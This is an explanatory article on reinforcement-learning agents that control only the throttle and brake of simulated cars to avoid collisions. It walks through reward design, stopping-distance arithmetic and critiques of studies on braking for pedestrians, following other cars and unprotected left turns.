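# Reinforcement-learning agents that control throttle and brake to avoid collisions, and how they fare on unseen road layouts

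## What does an agent that controls throttle and brake do?

Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score, and adjusts itself to score higher. Researchers use it, mostly in simulators, to train agents that drive. Many of these agents operate the whole car, but others control only its speed. Several times a second, a speed-only agent decides how hard to accelerate or brake, while a separate, much simpler program steers. Its typical tasks are stopping for a pedestrian, following another car, and turning left across oncoming traffic. It can become very good on the roads where it trained, but that does not show how well it will avoid collisions on a road layout it has never encountered.

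### Speed and steering as separate jobs

The vehicle that the agent controls is called the ego vehicle. Controlling its speed along its path is called longitudinal control, and steering it is called lateral control. Separating the two makes sense because on an ordinary road the lane fixes most of the path, and a geometric rule can keep the car in the middle of the lane. It is harder to write a rule for when to go and when to stop, because that depends on what other people do.

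A common choice for the steering is the Stanley controller, which takes its name from the driverless car that Stanford University entered in the DARPA Grand Challenge, a desert race, in 2005. As *Control Strategies for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) sets out, it works from two errors: the angle between the car's heading and the path (heading error), and the car's sideways distance from the path (cross-track error). In its basic form the rule is

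steering angle = heading error + arctan(k × cross-track error / speed)

where k is a constant that an engineer tunes. A car that has drifted left of its path steers right, and because the formula divides by speed, the sideways correction is gentler when the car is going fast. Nothing in the rule comes from learning.

In *Worst Cases Policy Gradients* (2019), Tang, Zhang and Salakhutdinov paired this controller with an agent that outputs only acceleration, and trained the agent on left turns and highway merges. *Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* (2021) uses the same pairing to follow a car in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. The agent's neural network outputs a number between −1 and 1, which the software scales to an acceleration, and the Stanley controller keeps the car in its lane.

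Other vehicles can use the same arrangement. In *A Safe and Efficient Control Strategy for a Weakly Instrumented Wheeled Loader* (2026), a learned controller handles the speed of a construction machine and a fixed proportional rule steers it. The agent only tracks a commanded speed, but it receives the steering angle and the angle's rate of change so that it can adapt its speed in sharp turns. These inputs are also relevant to road driving, because speed and steering affect each other even when they are controlled separately, and a car that enters a bend too fast will run wide however good its steering rule is.

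Speed-only agents are a minority. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) surveys around 100 papers that use CARLA and classifies only about thirteen as speed-only. Some of these agents set the acceleration or the pedals directly, while others choose a target and leave a PID controller to reach it. PID is a standard feedback rule that corrects in proportion to the present error (P), the accumulated past error (I) and the error's rate of change (D).

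A PID controller can control throttle and brake by itself if the task is only to hold a given speed. In *Simulating an Autonomous System in CARLA using ROS 2* (2025), it keeps a simulated car at about walking pace while a geometric rule steers towards a point further along the path. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) similarly combines PID speed control with Stanley steering. But these controllers only follow the targets they are given, so a higher-level component has to decide what speed is safe.

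An agent that controls throttle and brake usually sets both with one signed number. The agent in *Dreaming Across Towns* (2026) has 21 levels from −1 to 1, with positive values for throttle and negative ones for brake. It also chooses among seven steering-wheel positions, which gives it 7 × 21 = 147 possible actions. Without steering, it would have only 21, which suggests how much smaller the learning problem would be.

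### Stopping distance and time to collision

Suppose a car travels at speed v and brakes with constant deceleration a. It comes to rest after v/a seconds. Its average speed on the way down is v/2, so its stopping distance, counted from the moment the brakes act, is

v/2 × v/a = v²/(2a)

Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so doubling the speed quadruples the distance. Before the brakes act, the car also travels a reaction distance of v × τ, where v is its speed and τ is the delay. *How to Brake?* (Wang, Sidorenko and Thunberg, 2025) models the cars around its learning agent this way, with a delay while the emergency message travels by radio. For a human driver, τ is a second or more. A computer reacts faster but still has a delay. The agent that Tang and colleagues trained holds each action for 0.4 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 5.6 metres.

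Tang and colleagues limit braking to 4 m/s², which is firm but well short of a full emergency stop on dry asphalt, at about 8 m/s². From 50 km/h (13.9 m/s), a car stops in 24 metres at 4 m/s² and 12 metres at 8 m/s². A one-second delay before braking adds 14 metres to either distance.

Time to collision (TTC) is the number of seconds until impact if both parties keep their present speeds. It equals the gap between them divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. For a pedestrian standing 40 metres ahead of the car in the example, TTC is 2.9 seconds. If the car brakes at 4 m/s² after a one-second delay, it stops in 38 metres, just short of the pedestrian. If the pedestrian is standing 30 metres ahead, TTC is 2.2 seconds, and with the same delay and braking the car hits the pedestrian at about 29 km/h.

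TTC is a useful but incomplete measure of collision risk. The TTC at which a car must react to a standing obstacle is τ + v/(2a), which rises with speed. With the figures above it is 2.7 seconds at 50 km/h and 4.5 seconds at 100 km/h, so a threshold that is ample in town is too low on a motorway. TTC also misses the risk of following too closely. When one car follows another at five metres and both are doing 50 km/h, TTC is infinite because the gap is not closing, yet the car behind is in serious danger of a collision if the car in front brakes.

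Braking as hard as possible is not always best. Wang and colleagues consider three cars in a line, where the first makes an emergency stop and the last brakes as hard as it can. If the middle car also brakes at its limit, the last car may hit it, when gentler braking could have prevented the crash. They trained an agent that controls the middle car's deceleration, but not its steering, to keep down the total harm to all three cars. They calculate this harm from the vehicles' masses and the square of their relative speed at impact.

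### Cruise control and emergency braking without learning

Ordinary cars with adaptive cruise control already control their own speed without reinforcement learning. The driver sets a speed and a following gap, usually expressed as a time. A two-second gap at 50 km/h is about 28 metres. A radar or camera measures the distance to the car ahead and how fast that distance is changing. The system holds the set speed when the lane is clear. When there is a car ahead, a simple version of the controller computes an acceleration from two differences: the actual gap minus the desired gap, and the speed of the car ahead minus the speed of the driver's car.

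Automatic emergency braking intervenes only when a crash looks likely. In *How Does Automatic Emergency Braking Know When To Stop?*, Mihalascu describes the sequence, which starts when a camera identifies the object and radar measures its distance and closing speed. The software then estimates the time to collision, allowing for sensor error, changing trajectories and the chance that the driver will still brake or swerve. Most systems first warn the driver or briefly pre-charge the brakes, then brake automatically if the driver does nothing and the risk becomes critical. The system releases the brakes when the danger has passed, and on many cars the driver can override it by steering or accelerating.

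The difficult part is calibrating when to brake. Braking too late fails to prevent the crash, while braking needlessly startles the driver and may cause a different crash. A learning agent faces the same trade-off, but its designers set the balance through rewards instead of thresholds.

Avoiding a single obstacle straight ahead may not need a neural network, because a one-line equation describes the physics. Learning is easier to justify when the right moment to brake or accelerate depends on several other road users at once. For example, cruise control does not calculate whether the gap between two oncoming cars is long enough to turn through.

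### The learning loop

During training, the agent receives an observation at each time step and chooses an action. The simulator then advances the world by a fraction of a second and returns a reward (a single number) and the next observation. An episode ends when the car reaches its goal, crashes or runs out of time, and then a new one begins. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the observation is 16 numbers that encode the positions, headings and velocities of the nearest vehicles, and the action is a single acceleration.

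An agent's observation may not contain everything that matters. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes the observation from the underlying state of the world and notes that the theory often assumes, for simplicity, that the observation reveals the state. This assumption rarely holds on a road. Other drivers' intentions are hidden, and a single camera image does not show how fast anything is moving, which the agent needs to know to decide when to brake. A common way to provide information about speed is to feed the network several recent images together.

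*Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) divides a robot's work into seeing, thinking and acting. Many speed-control agents skip the seeing because the simulator gives them the exact position and speed of every nearby vehicle, which a real car would have to infer from its sensors. Researchers call this privileged input, and it makes the task much easier.

The rule that turns what the agent observes into an action is its policy, usually written π. The aim of training is a policy that earns a high return, meaning the sum of all rewards from now to the end of the episode, with later rewards counting for less. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, give the standard definition, which written out is

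Rₜ = rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + … 

up to the last step. Here rₜ is the reward at step t, and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

The choice of γ affects braking. Suppose the agent acts ten times a second and the penalty for a crash is 100 points. At 50 km/h, with braking at 4 m/s², it must start braking for a stationary obstacle at the latest about 1.7 seconds, or 17 steps, before it would otherwise hit it. At that moment, the discounted penalty is 84 points with γ = 0.99 but only 17 with γ = 0.9. A modest reward for keeping up speed could outweigh the smaller penalty until it is too late to stop.

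The value function, V(s), is the return that the agent can expect on average if it starts in state s and follows its policy from there. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a and then follows the policy. Reward reflects only the current moment, so an agent can receive a good reward in a state whose value is low. For example, a car doing 50 km/h with a pedestrian standing 20 metres ahead may still be receiving a good reward for making progress, but if it can brake only at 4 m/s² and cannot steer away, the value of its state is already very low because it cannot stop in time.

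### Three ways to learn a policy

DQN, DDPG and PPO are common algorithms in this field. All three are model-free, meaning the agent learns from experience without building a model of how the world responds. Delavari and colleagues found that more than 80% of the CARLA studies they surveyed use model-free methods.

The deep Q-network (DQN) suits an agent with a short list of actions, such as accelerate, hold speed and brake. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained a network that outputs an estimate of Q for each action. Training moved each estimate towards the reward just received plus γ times the highest estimate for the next state. The agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes takes a random one to explore, and it learns from a random sample of stored past experience.

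DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) handles continuous actions, such as any acceleration between −4 and 4 m/s². DQN would have to search that range for the best value at every step. Lillicrap and colleagues judged this too slow, so they trained two networks. The critic estimates Q, and the actor chooses the action and learns to shift it in whichever direction raises the critic's estimate.

The objection to DQN is weaker for an agent that does not steer. Lillicrap and colleagues point out that the number of discrete actions grows exponentially with the number of things to control. For example, three settings for each of seven joints in a robot arm make 2,187 combinations. Speed is only one dimension, and a couple of dozen levels cover it quite finely. That may be why both kinds of algorithm are used in speed-only agents.

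Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) adjusts the policy directly. It collects a batch of driving data with the current policy, then makes the actions that turned out better than expected more likely. Until it collects the next batch, it removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than a set proportion, often 20%. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, tested this limit on seven simulated robot tasks, using a scale on which a random policy scores 0 and the best result scores 1. The average score was 0.82 with the 20% limit and −0.39 with no limit, mostly because of a very low score on one task.

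### Why training happens in simulation

An agent that learns by trial and error makes mistakes as it trains, which can be dangerous in a real car. In *CARLA*, the paper that introduced the simulator of the same name, Dosovitskiy, Ros and colleagues (2017) give the example of a child running into the road, a scene too dangerous to stage with a real car. They add that even one robotic car takes substantial money and staff. Training also requires a lot of driving. Their own reinforcement-learning agent, which controlled steering as well as speed, trained for 10 million steps, or roughly 12 days of non-stop driving, and they describe this as little by the standards of the field.

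CARLA simulates a city in three dimensions. One program runs the physics and draws the scene, and a second, containing the agent, sends it steering, throttle and brake commands. Other cars keep to their lanes and obey traffic lights. Pedestrians mostly use pavements and crossings but can step into the road anywhere. The agent can receive camera images or, as privileged input, the exact location of every moving object. According to Delavari and colleagues, later versions add lidar and radar, and model details such as wheel friction and suspension.

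Other simulators leave out different parts of the world. SUMO, an open-source program from the German Aerospace Center, simulates thousands of vehicles moving through a network of lanes, each under a simple rule for following the one in front. It produces no camera images and models little vehicle physics, so it runs fast and suits agents that take positions and speeds as input. PreScan, a commercial package from Siemens, focuses on simulating what radar, cameras and lidar would register in a scene, and engineers use it to develop driver-assistance functions such as emergency braking. Some researchers write their own simulators, as Tang and colleagues did with a flat, two-dimensional world about 200 metres on each side.

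The choice affects how a result can be interpreted. An agent trained among SUMO's default vehicles has encountered mostly orderly drivers, and one that received exact positions has never had to handle a pedestrian the camera missed. CARLA's maps, called towns, are also interchangeable, so a researcher can move a trained agent to different streets while keeping the car, sensors and rules governing traffic the same.

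## How does an agent learn to brake for an obstacle and to follow a car?

In an early study of learned braking, *Autonomous Braking System via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Chae, Kang and colleagues (2017) took the simplest crash to avoid, one with a single pedestrian on a straight road. They trained a deep Q-network that controls when and how hard the car brakes but cannot accelerate or steer. Their main result, which is simple enough to check by hand, was that the car had no collisions when the warning time was above a certain value. Later researchers borrowed much of the design.

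### One pedestrian on a straight road

Each training episode starts with the car at a random speed between 10 and 60 km/h and a pedestrian standing at the roadside, five seconds' drive ahead. In half the episodes, the pedestrian stays there. In the other half, the pedestrian crosses at 2 to 4 m/s (a jog or a run), stepping out when the time to collision (TTC) reaches a value that Chae and colleagues drew at random between 1.5 and 4 seconds.

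The agent receives the car's speed and the pedestrian's position relative to the car, along and across the road, for each of the last five time steps, or 15 numbers covering half a second. The input doesn't label which of the two kinds of episode this is, but a pedestrian who has begun to move shows up as a changing position. The positions are privileged input from the simulator, PreScan, with slight noise added.

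The agent picks one of four actions ten times a second: no braking, or braking at 2.9, 5.9 or 9.8 m/s². The strongest braking is somewhat harder than an ordinary car can manage on dry asphalt. The study counts an episode as a collision if the car comes within 3 metres of a crossing pedestrian, so some of its collisions are near misses.

### What the reward charges for

The reward at each step is

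r = −(α·d² + β)·Δv − (η·v² + λ)·C

Here d is the distance along the road to the pedestrian, Δv is the speed the car lost in that step, v is its speed, and C is 1 if the car has just crossed the 3-metre line and 0 otherwise. Chae and colleagues set α = 0.001, β = 0.1, η = 0.01 and λ = 100. No term is positive, so the agent is trained to keep its total penalty as small as possible.

The braking term penalizes the agent for slowing down, and the penalty is larger when the pedestrian is farther away. One step of full braking reduces the speed by 0.98 m/s, which incurs a penalty of about 2.5 points at 50 metres and about 0.12 at 5 metres. Without this term, the agent could avoid every penalty by stopping as soon as a pedestrian came into view. The term also affects how the trained agent brakes. In an example run, the agent brakes weakly at first, about 20 metres from the pedestrian, then hard,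 and stops about 5 metres short. A passenger would probably prefer the hard braking to come earlier, but the formula penalizes early braking more.

The crash penalty is 100 points plus a part that grows with the square of the speed. Chae and colleagues added the speed-dependent part so that the agent would still slow down when it could no longer avoid a collision. But with their weights, it comes to only 2.8 points at 60 km/h. Reducing the impact speed by 1 m/s lowers the crash penalty by roughly 0.02·v points and adds a braking penalty of 0.001·d² + 0.1, where v is the speed in m/s and d is the distance to the obstacle in metres. If we ignore discounting, braking before an unavoidable crash at 60 km/h therefore increases the total reward only within about 15 metres of the obstacle, and below 18 km/h it never does. The idea is sound, but a designer who wanted to limit injuries would need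 a much larger η, the weight on the speed-dependent part.

### A separate memory for crashes

Even with this reward, training did not settle at first, because crashes become rare in the agent's stored experience once it drives fairly well. Chae and colleagues kept only the latest 10,000 steps, or about 200 episodes if each lasts five seconds, so once the agent stops crashing, it soon has almost no stored examples of braking too late.

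To fix this, they added a second store, called the trauma memory, with room for 1,000 steps that involved collisions. Each update then used 32 random steps from the ordinary memory and 10 from the trauma memory, however long ago those crashes had happened. The agent's total reward levelled off at a high value after about 2,000 episodes with the trauma memory, but kept fluctuating without it.

Prioritised experience replay generalises the same idea. It samples a stored step more often if the network's estimate for that step was badly wrong, whether or not the step was a crash. Mokhtari and Wagner (2021), in *Pedestrian Collision Avoidance for Autonomous Vehicles at Unsignalized Intersection Using Deep Q-Network*, used it to train a throttle-and-brake agent that turns left through a crowd in CARLA, with exact pedestrian positions as input. It made little difference in 250 test runs. The agent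 succeeded in 93% of runs with it and 92% without, and neither version hit anyone. Tang and colleagues instead changed the objective so that the agent trains for bad outcomes as well as the average one.

### Were the remaining crashes unavoidable?

After training, Chae and colleagues ran 10,000 trials with a crossing pedestrian at each of 16 TTC values from 0.9 to 3.9 seconds. There were no collisions at 1.5 seconds or above. Zero collisions in 10,000 trials puts the true rate at each of those values below about 0.03%, with 95% confidence, for pedestrians who behave like the simulated ones. There were collisions below 1.5 seconds, which Chae and colleagues attribute to cars going too fast to stop even under full braking. When the pedestrian stayed at the roadside, the agent always drove past without a needless stop, so it had not just learned to stop for every pedestrian. It also passed simulated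 versions of an official braking test.

A little algebra tests this explanation. When the pedestrian steps out, the car is v × TTC metres away, and it must stop 3 metres short. Full braking takes v²/(2 × 9.8) metres. The car can therefore stop in time only if

TTC ≥ v/19.6 + 3/v

At 60 km/h the limit is 1.03 seconds, so high speed cannot explain the collisions at 1.1 and 1.3 seconds, at least if the brakes act at once. The 3/v part of the formula raises the limit for slow cars. At 10 km/h the limit is 1.22 seconds, because a car that slow is already close to the 3-metre line when the pedestrian moves. With a TTC of 0.9 seconds, it starts 2.5 metres from the pedestrian, already over the line. The limit is lowest at about 28 km/h, where it is 0.78 seconds.

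Starting speeds are spread evenly between 10 and 60 km/h, so the same formula gives the share of trials in which no controller could have stopped in time. The last column of the table shows this share with a delay of one time step before the brakes act.

| TTC when the pedestrian steps out | Reported collision rate | Stopping impossible, no delay | Stopping impossible, 0.1 s delay |
|---|---|---|---|
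| 0.9 s | 61.29% | 37% | 76% |
| 1.1 s | 18.85% | 3% | 12% |
| 1.3 s | 0.74% | 0% | 0.5% |
| 1.5 s and above | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The explanation fails if the brakes act instantly, since perfect braking would then have prevented many of these collisions. But some delay is realistic, because the agent needs at least one step to register that the pedestrian has moved, and PreScan models the car's dynamics. Adding a delay of a tenth of a second brings the calculated figures much closer to the reported ones. At 0.9 seconds the calculated figure is too high, perhaps because some cars get past before the pedestrian reaches their path. Most of the remaining crashes were probably unavoidable, but at 1.1 seconds some probably were not. Testing a dummy controller that brakes fully as soon as the pedestrian moves would have shown how many were avoidable.

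The training range may also explain the collisions. In training, pedestrians always stepped out at least 1.5 seconds before the car would reach them. The agent got perfect scores only within that range, and all the collisions in the table happened outside it.

### Adding the throttle

An agent that can only brake cannot start moving again after it stops. *Autonomous Braking and Throttle System* (Dubey, Kasad and Agrawal, 2021) added control of the accelerator. Its agent, trained with DDPG in the CARLA simulator, controls both pedals through one signed output and does not steer. Its input is the relative position and velocity of one other object over the last ten steps, taken directly from the simulator.

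The agent trained separately on two scenarios. In the first, an obstacle such as a parked car stands 60 metres ahead, and the ego vehicle starts at a speed between 30 and 100 km/h. In the second, the ego vehicle and another car both start 45 metres from a junction, at random speeds in the same range, and the other car ignores the traffic rules. The episode in this second scenario continues after the danger has passed, so the agent also has to learn to pull away.

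The reward keeps the general form that Chae and colleagues used, but penalises throttle as well as brake. It also gives 0.5 points for each safe step and penalises stopping too far from the obstacle and, at the junction, crossing too fast. In the one junction run that Dubey and colleagues plot, the agent eases off the throttle, brakes to a standstill as the other car crosses, and then accelerates again. This is the intended behaviour, but they report no collision rate, and the cars always start from the same places. The study is therefore weaker evidence that the network drives safely than that it can learn to use both pedals.

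The printed weights also look odd. The penalty for distance is ten times as high as in the 2017 study, so the agent loses about 36 points for one step of full braking at 60 metres, compared with about 58 for a crash at 100 km/h. If the agent was trained with these weights, and the distance is in metres, two steps of hard braking at that range lose more points than the crash they are meant to prevent. An agent that starts at 100 km/h has to brake almost at once, at about 7 m/s², to stop 5 metres short of the obstacle, and it would then lose more points by stopping than by crashing. Dubey and colleagues attribute the dips in their reward curve to starts too fast for any braking to prevent a crash, but the reward itself may be partly responsible.

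A designer can avoid this trap by charging for danger instead of for braking. *Reinforcement Learning Enhancement Using Vector Semantic Representation and Symbolic Reasoning* (2026) has such a term in the reward for a PPO agent that also controls both pedals through one output. Leaving out a small constant that prevents division by zero, the penalty is

−ζ·v²/d

with a further fixed penalty on impact. Here ζ is a weight and d is the distance to the pedestrian. Stopping within d metres takes a deceleration of v²/(2d), so this penalty is proportional to how hard the car would have to brake from where it is now. It is small when the pedestrian is far off and climbs steeply if the agent leaves braking late. Separate terms reward speed and discourage jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as jolting. This agent has a harder job than the others in one respect, because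 its input is a greyscale image from a dashboard camera and not a list of positions.

### Following a car by formula

An emergency stop is over in seconds, while following another car can last a whole journey. For most of that time no crash is imminent, so a reward that only punishes crashes would teach the agent very little about how to drive. Traffic engineers have had formulas for the task since the 1950s, and researchers now often compare their agents with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM). Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used it to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. It calculates a car's acceleration from its speed v, the gap s to the car ahead and the closing speed Δv:

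acceleration = a·[1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (s\*/s)²]

s\* = s₀ + v·T + v·Δv/(2√(a·b))

v₀ is the driver's preferred speed, a is the maximum acceleration, b is a comfortable braking rate, s₀ is the gap in standing traffic and T is the preferred time gap. The model uses these to calculate s\*, the gap the driver would like at this moment.

On an empty road, the term with s\* vanishes, and the car accelerates more and more gently until it reaches v₀. In traffic, its acceleration depends mainly on s\*, the desired gap. If a and b are both 2 m/s², T is 1 second and s₀ is 2.5 metres, the desired gap at 50 km/h is about 16 metres behind a car going the same speed and about 34 metres behind one going 18 km/h slower. The car therefore starts braking long before it gets close to the slower one.

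For a stationary obstacle, the formula gives a braking rate of roughly B²/b, where B = v²/(2s) is the steady braking needed to stop in time and b is the comfortable rate. If B is below b, the car brakes more gently than B at first and harder later. If B is above b, the car brakes harder than B until the situation is under control. Treiber and colleagues describe the model as collision-free for this reason, but that is true only in theory, because the formula sets no limit on braking. A car travelling at 50 km/h, 12 metres from a stationary obstacle, needs to brake at about 8 m/s². The formula gives 32 m/s², around four times what a real car can do.

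### Learning to follow from recorded traffic

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Safe, Efficient, and Comfortable Velocity Control based on Reinforcement Learning*, trained a DDPG agent on recordings of real traffic. The recordings cover 500 metres of the I-80 motorway near San Francisco on one afternoon in 2005, and contain 1,341 stretches of at least 15 seconds in which one car follows another. In the simulation, the car ahead repeats its recorded movements and the agent controls the car behind. The agent receives exact values for its own speed, the gap and the speed difference between the cars. It outputs an acceleration between −3 and 3 m/s² and does not steer.

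The reward is the sum of three terms with equal weight:

- **Safety:** log(TTC/7) when TTC is below 7 seconds, and zero otherwise. This is −0.7 at 3.5 seconds and −1.9 at 1 second, and it falls without limit as TTC approaches zero, so the formula needs no separate crash penalty.
- **Headway:** a value that peaks at about 0.65 when the time headway is 1.3 seconds and falls away on both sides. Time headway is the time between the two cars passing the same point.
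- **Jerk:** −jerk²/3600. The divisor is the square of the largest jerk possible in the simulation, a swing from full acceleration to full braking in a tenth of a second.

Headway dominates the reward in ordinary driving, even though the terms have equal weights. TTC is above 7 seconds most of the time, and a jerk of 5 m/s³, about the most the trained agent produces, lowers the reward by only 0.007 points. The trained agent receives about 0.64 points per step, almost the maximum.

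The preferred headway came from the recorded drivers, who were in heavy afternoon traffic. Zhu and colleagues note that several American driver-training programmes consider a headway under 2 seconds hard to manage safely, and that Germany recommends 1.8 seconds. An agent trained with this reward will follow more closely than these guidelines advise, however well it learns.

Even so, the agent had fewer close calls than the human drivers. TTC fell below 5 seconds at some point in about 8% of the agent's drives, compared with nearly 35% of the human drives. The agent's headway stayed between 1 and 2 seconds, while the human drivers' headway ranged from almost zero to 6 seconds.

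This comparison favours the agent because its reward included TTC, the measure Zhu and colleagues used to compare it with drivers, who had other things to attend to. The agent also had perfect measurements and a car that responded instantly. Zhu and colleagues set aside 30% of the recordings for testing but kept the version of the agent that scored highest on them, so the test was not fully independent. The agent did about equally well on the training and test recordings, which suggests that it had not just memorised particular cars. But all the recordings come from the same piece of motorway, so they can't be used to test the agent on another road.

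### Mixing human driving into the training

*Modified DDPG car-following model with a real-world human driving experience* adds recorded human driving to the agent's memory. The agent, whose steering is set by a fixed rule, first trains in the CARLA simulator behind a car whose speed varies randomly. It then continues training with a mixed memory, in which 60% of the samples come from about 24 minutes of real driving, scored with the same reward, and the rest come from its own driving in the simulator.

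Mixing recorded driving with new driving in the simulator matters. A network that copied the recorded drivers failed at the start of the evaluation, and so did a DDPG agent that learned from the recordings alone. DDPG's critic has to estimate the value of actions that no recorded driver took, and these estimates can be badly wrong unless new experience in the simulator corrects them.

In a 150-second test behind a recorded car, the lowest time to collision (TTC) was 3.37 seconds for the two-stage agent, 1.98 for the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM) and 1.73 for the real driver. Without human data, the same agent's TTC fell to 0.48 seconds, nearly a crash, after a million steps of training. This test covers only one drive, and the researchers chose the 60% mixture because it did best on that drive. Five further tests are more convincing because they use I-80 recordings that were not used in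 training. The two-stage agent had the highest minimum TTC in four of them, and its TTC never fell below 3.5 seconds.

The IDM may look worse here than it should. It was calibrated to the human recordings with a time gap of 1 second, whereas the agent's reward favoured 1.5 seconds. A longer gap usually raises the minimum TTC, whether or not the car has learned anything. Running the IDM with a 1.5-second gap would have separated the effect of learning from the effect of the target gap.

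### Radar and a delay

Most of these agents received exact positions and acted without delay. *Drowsiness-Aware Adaptive Autonomous Braking System based on Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Hafidi, De Giovanni and colleagues, 2026) relaxed both conditions. Its agent follows a car in CARLA using the distance and relative speed from a simulated radar. The agent, a variant of the deep Q-network, chooses among six actions: four levels of braking, coasting and full throttle. The reward favours a gap of at least two seconds.

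Only one of the six actions moves the car forward, so an agent that explores at random barely moves. Hafidi and colleagues therefore had the agent choose full throttle 80% of the time during the first 50 episodes, which also gave it some early crashes to learn from.

The delay depends on a second network, which estimates from heart signals whether the driver is drowsy. When it detects drowsiness, the software holds back the agent's action by half a second to imitate a slow human reaction. This tests whether the agent can cope with lag, although an automatic brake has no obvious need for such a delay. With the delay, the agent braked slightly harder and kept almost the same average gap (22.89 metres, compared with 22.90 without it). The drowsiness signal is one of the agent's inputs, so it could learn a separate response for each condition, and a delay it could not detect would be a harder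 test.

The agent failed in one of 1,000 test episodes, each 30 seconds long, which is compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.6%. The traffic was simple, with one car ahead that followed fixed speed profiles and no other cars cutting in.

### Watching the car behind

In *Advanced Longitudinal Control and Collision Avoidance for High-Risk Edge Cases*, Chen, Gong and Yang (2025) trained a DDPG agent to allow for the car behind as well as the one in front. The agent controls the acceleration of the middle car of three, and its input is eight numbers: the gaps in front and behind, and the speed and acceleration of each car.

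A collision costs a large fixed penalty, for example 3,000 points. At every other step the reward is

C₃ − w₁/(front gap + C₁) − w₂/(rear gap + C₂)

where both gaps exclude the vehicles' lengths and a minimum safety distance, w₁ and w₂ are weights, and the other letters are constants. Each fraction grows steeply as its gap shrinks. If the outer cars stay a fixed distance apart and C₁ and C₂ are negligible, equal weights make the exact middle the best position. Making w₁ four times w₂ moves the best position back until the front gap is twice the rear one. (The printed solution has this ratio upside down, but the agent learns from the reward and not from the solution.)

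Chen and colleagues also tried a flat reward for each step without a collision. The agent learned in about 400 episodes, compared with 1,000 for the gap-based reward. But the flat reward is the same at a gap of 3 metres as at 10, so it doesn't reward the agent for keeping a margin.

In tests, the agent avoided a collision in all five dangerous situations it faced: two in which a vehicle cut in, two emergency stops, and one with a line of several learning cars between a braking car and a truck. It also carried out a manoeuvre that a rule with a fixed braking threshold cannot produce. When a truck cut in behind it, the agent briefly accelerated towards a car that was already braking, to make room behind, and then braked harder.

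Chen and colleagues' main result comes from a broader test with three cars. They combined 20 braking rates for the front car with 20 for the rear car, from 0 to 7.5 m/s², and ran each pair 100 times. They calculated success over the pairs that left enough room for the middle car, and counted any gap under 2 metres as a collision. The learned agent succeeded in 99% of cases and the baseline in 36.77%. In a separate check in CARLA, which used positions from cameras, the learning cars stopped without collisions on a straight road. No test involved a bend or a junction.

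### Was the baseline a fair one?

The difference between 99% and 36.77% depends heavily on the baseline, which is very simple. It brakes at 7.5 m/s² when the time to collision with the car ahead falls below 1.4 seconds, and otherwise does nothing. Chen and colleagues describe it as a combination of cruise control and emergency braking, but the procedure they list has no step that maintains a following distance. They took its figures from a US Federal Highway Administration guide but designed the controller themselves.

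The baseline rule is bound to fail some of these tests. If the car ahead also brakes at 7.5 m/s², both cars lose speed at the same rate once the rule triggers. The closing speed then stays constant, and the cars collide 1.4 seconds later unless the car ahead stops first. In a hard stop from high speed, the rule therefore starts braking too late. If the car ahead brakes gently, the rule still brakes at full force, which needlessly reduces the gap to the car behind. The rule also ignores the car behind, although half of the test is about the rear gap.

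The result shows that a controller should consider the car behind, but not that it has to learn to do so, because the two controllers differ both in what they take into account and in how they were made. A fairer comparison would use a hand-written rule with access to the same eight numbers. Weak baselines are a problem in other studies too. Mokhtari and Wagner compared their agent with CARLA's built-in driver, which hit a pedestrian in 62% of runs.

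Wang and colleagues compared their agent, which also controls the middle car of three, with a stronger baseline. This baseline is a set of formulas that finds the best constant deceleration for the middle car, given the speeds, gaps and braking capacities of all three. The learned agent can vary its braking during the stop. It reduced total harm further than the formulas did, and at some distances between the cars it avoided collisions that the formulas did not. But it was less reliable alone than combined with the formulas, so Wang and colleagues settled on a hybrid in which the formulas act as a safeguard on the learned policy.

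## How does an agent learn to turn left across oncoming traffic?

Before turning left across oncoming traffic, a car has to decide whether a gap will still be long enough when it crosses, which traffic engineers call gap acceptance. In an unprotected left turn, no signal stops the oncoming cars, so the answer depends partly on what their drivers do in the next few seconds, whereas a car following another reacts to something already in front of it. The task suits an agent that controls only speed, because the path through the junction is known and the agent only has to choose when to go.

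*From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026) compares 21 driving behaviours and finds that the unprotected left turn has the highest safety load. The driver has to watch oncoming cars and pedestrians on two crossings while keeping the car stable through the curve. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) lists crashes during these turns among the prominent types of junction crash for self-driving cars, and calculates the passengers and profit a driverless-taxi operator would lose by limiting the turns.

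### One gap, three kinds of driver

Suppose a car waiting at a junction has to travel 16 metres to clear the oncoming lane. If it accelerates at 2 m/s², this takes 4 seconds. In that time, an oncoming car that keeps to 50 km/h covers 56 metres. It covers 40 metres if its driver yields by braking at 2 m/s², and 72 metres if the driver accelerates at the same rate. A gap of 60 metres is therefore long enough if the driver yields or keeps a constant speed, but too short if the driver accelerates. A wider junction would need a longer gap.

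When the agent has to decide whether to turn, all three drivers look the same. It could wait a second to see what the oncoming car does, but by then an accelerating car would be only 45 metres away, leaving too little room to turn.

The usual hand-written rule is to turn if the time to collision (TTC) with the nearest oncoming car is above a threshold. This assumes the oncoming car will keep its speed, whatever its driver intends. In the example, a threshold of 4 seconds is enough if the driver keeps to 50 km/h, but it must be about 5.2 seconds to allow for a driver who accelerates. With the higher threshold, the car rejects every gap between 4 and 5.2 seconds, although most of them may be safe.

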